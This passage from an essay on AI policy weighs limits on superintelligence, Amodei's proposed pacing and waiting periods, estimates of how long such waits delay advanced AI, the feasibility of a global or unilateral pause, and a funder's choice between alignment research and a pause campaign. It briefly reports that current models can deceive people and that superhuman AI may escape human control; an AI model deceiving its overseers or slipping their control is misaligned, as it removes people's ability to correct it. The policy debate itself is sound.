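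Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, proposed a rule of this kind on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

Such a rule would work whether or not alignment is solvable. If nobody could ever demonstrate sufficient safeguards, nobody would get permission to continue, and the pause would become permanent. People wouldn't have to agree that alignment is unsolvable, so it would matter less if a proof of this were disputed.

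But the rule depends on what counts as "sufficient". The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks OpenAI's proposal amounts to having no limits. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, sees a similar difficulty in letting governments block dangerous models. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he writes that the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgements. He still wants governments to be able to block models, but he puts more hope in caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A regulator could enforce a cap without determining whether any particular system is safe.

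Altman and Brockman also give a reason for limits that doesn't depend on alignment being unsolvable. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), they warn that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Anyone who shares this worry should give a pause more than 4 in the solvable case.

### Pacing and stopping

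Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development but opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because that year's models were too primitive for alignment researchers to make good use of the extra time. He argues that researchers can learn far more from today's models, which can act as agents and deceive people. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

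*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines possible legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help develop its successors. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that people can build it safely. He adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is consistent with Anthropic's 2023 plan, but he doesn't say how likely unsolvability would have to be for Anthropic to stop.

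Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, criticizes Amodei in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) for asserting, without really arguing, that the risks can be very small. That belief matters a great deal in the funder's example, where the right choice depends on u.

Pacing AI development is mainly a response to alignment being too hard in practice, because more time helps researchers find a solution only if one exists. If alignment is unsolvable, pacing only postpones the danger, but the delay would still be worth something, since people would live longer and have more time to discover that alignment is unsolvable and agree to stop.

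Amodei's waiting period might delay superintelligence only briefly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone it by about four months. Researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the one being held back. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would postpone superintelligence by 37 days if companies kept it up. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The two estimates aren't independent, because both come from the AI Futures Project's model.

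Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so doing it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate that agreement. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as the US could without losing.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström compares Amodei's plan to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing down a little when the driver should stop. Häggström supposes that only six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic loses control, in which case a 14-day wait for each would add 84 days.

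*AI pause will likely backfire*, an older essay, makes the opposite objection, that a pause could harm alignment research. It argues that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable and that alignment research was poor before 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. Amodei's remark about bacteria supports this account of the past. But researchers would still have today's models during a pause, so the years before 2020 are a poor guide to how they would use the time. The objection would be stronger if they needed nearly superhuman systems to make progress.

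### Could anyone make a pause happen?

Amodei may be right that a pause is infeasible. Suppose the values of 4 and 8 for the campaign assumed a 50% chance of achieving a pause, but the real chance is 10%. The values then fall to 0.8 and 1.6, and the funder should keep funding research until the probability that alignment is unsolvable reaches 85%. Knowing for certain whether alignment is solvable is then worth 0.4 instead of 2, because the funder could do little if it were unsolvable.

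Being able to pause AI development and knowing whether to pause are worth more together than separately, which supports preparing for a pause before anyone knows whether it will be necessary. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government in July 2026 for tools to slow AI if needed.

The response so far has been weak. VandeHei and Allen point out that no new laws had passed eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford the rules and startups couldn't. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, given that Anthropic is winning. There are also some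 signs of support, such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsing the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

People can easily dismiss a company's warning when the company would benefit from the rules it wants. A company that stopped its own work, an approach called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), would be harder to accuse of self-interest. As Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, explains in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), employees who think their company is recklessly building world-ending technology should quit and take their concerns to the media and governments.

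The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes a campaign built mainly on SURA, according to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). Alexander wants to keep a fallback in which the more careful companies get as far ahead as they can and then use their lead to make their systems safer. Buterin objects that this amounts to openly racing to win. The fallback also fails if alignment is unsolvable, because the careful companies would have built the dangerous system themselves and would then spend their lead looking for a solution that doesn't exist.

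Geoffrey Irving, who helped develop AI safety via debate, suggests a more limited step in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). One company would stop capabilities research, move those staff to alignment and product work, and resume if nobody followed. This would help show whether a pause is feasible, which is the factor that moved the switch point from 43% to 85% in the funder's example. Irving warns that companies may find this no easier to accept than an ordinary pause, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals will do.

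Strong evidence of unsolvability could also make a pause more feasible by weakening the reason to race. If nobody can certify that a superhuman system is aligned, a government that builds one first takes a risk and may not gain an advantage. Rival governments would then share an interest in holding back, but only if they all believed the evidence.

### The danger of giving up too early

Talk of unsolvability could draw people and money away from a problem they could have solved. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that it is "disrespectful to human ingenuity" to call a challenge unsolvable without looking at it closely. Yudkowsky also wrote that the problem was more likely to be solvable but not solved in time than to be humanly impossible. If so, discouraging work on it would increase the risk of the more likely failure.

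Overestimating the probability that alignment is unsolvable also leads to losses. If the right probability is 25%, a fatalist who chooses the campaign gets 5 instead of 7.5, a loss of 2.5. If it is 60%, an optimist who chooses research gets 4 instead of 6.4, a loss of 2.4. With these payoffs, neither mistake is clearly safer, so overstating or understating the probability is a bad idea.

Concluding that a catastrophe is inevitable and doing nothing is the worst choice, worth 0 whether or not alignment is solvable. Unsolvability doesn't make a catastrophe inevitable, because people can still decide not to build superhuman systems. In the example, someone who is certain that alignment is unsolvable should value the campaign at 8, which is more than anyone who still hopes for a solution should.
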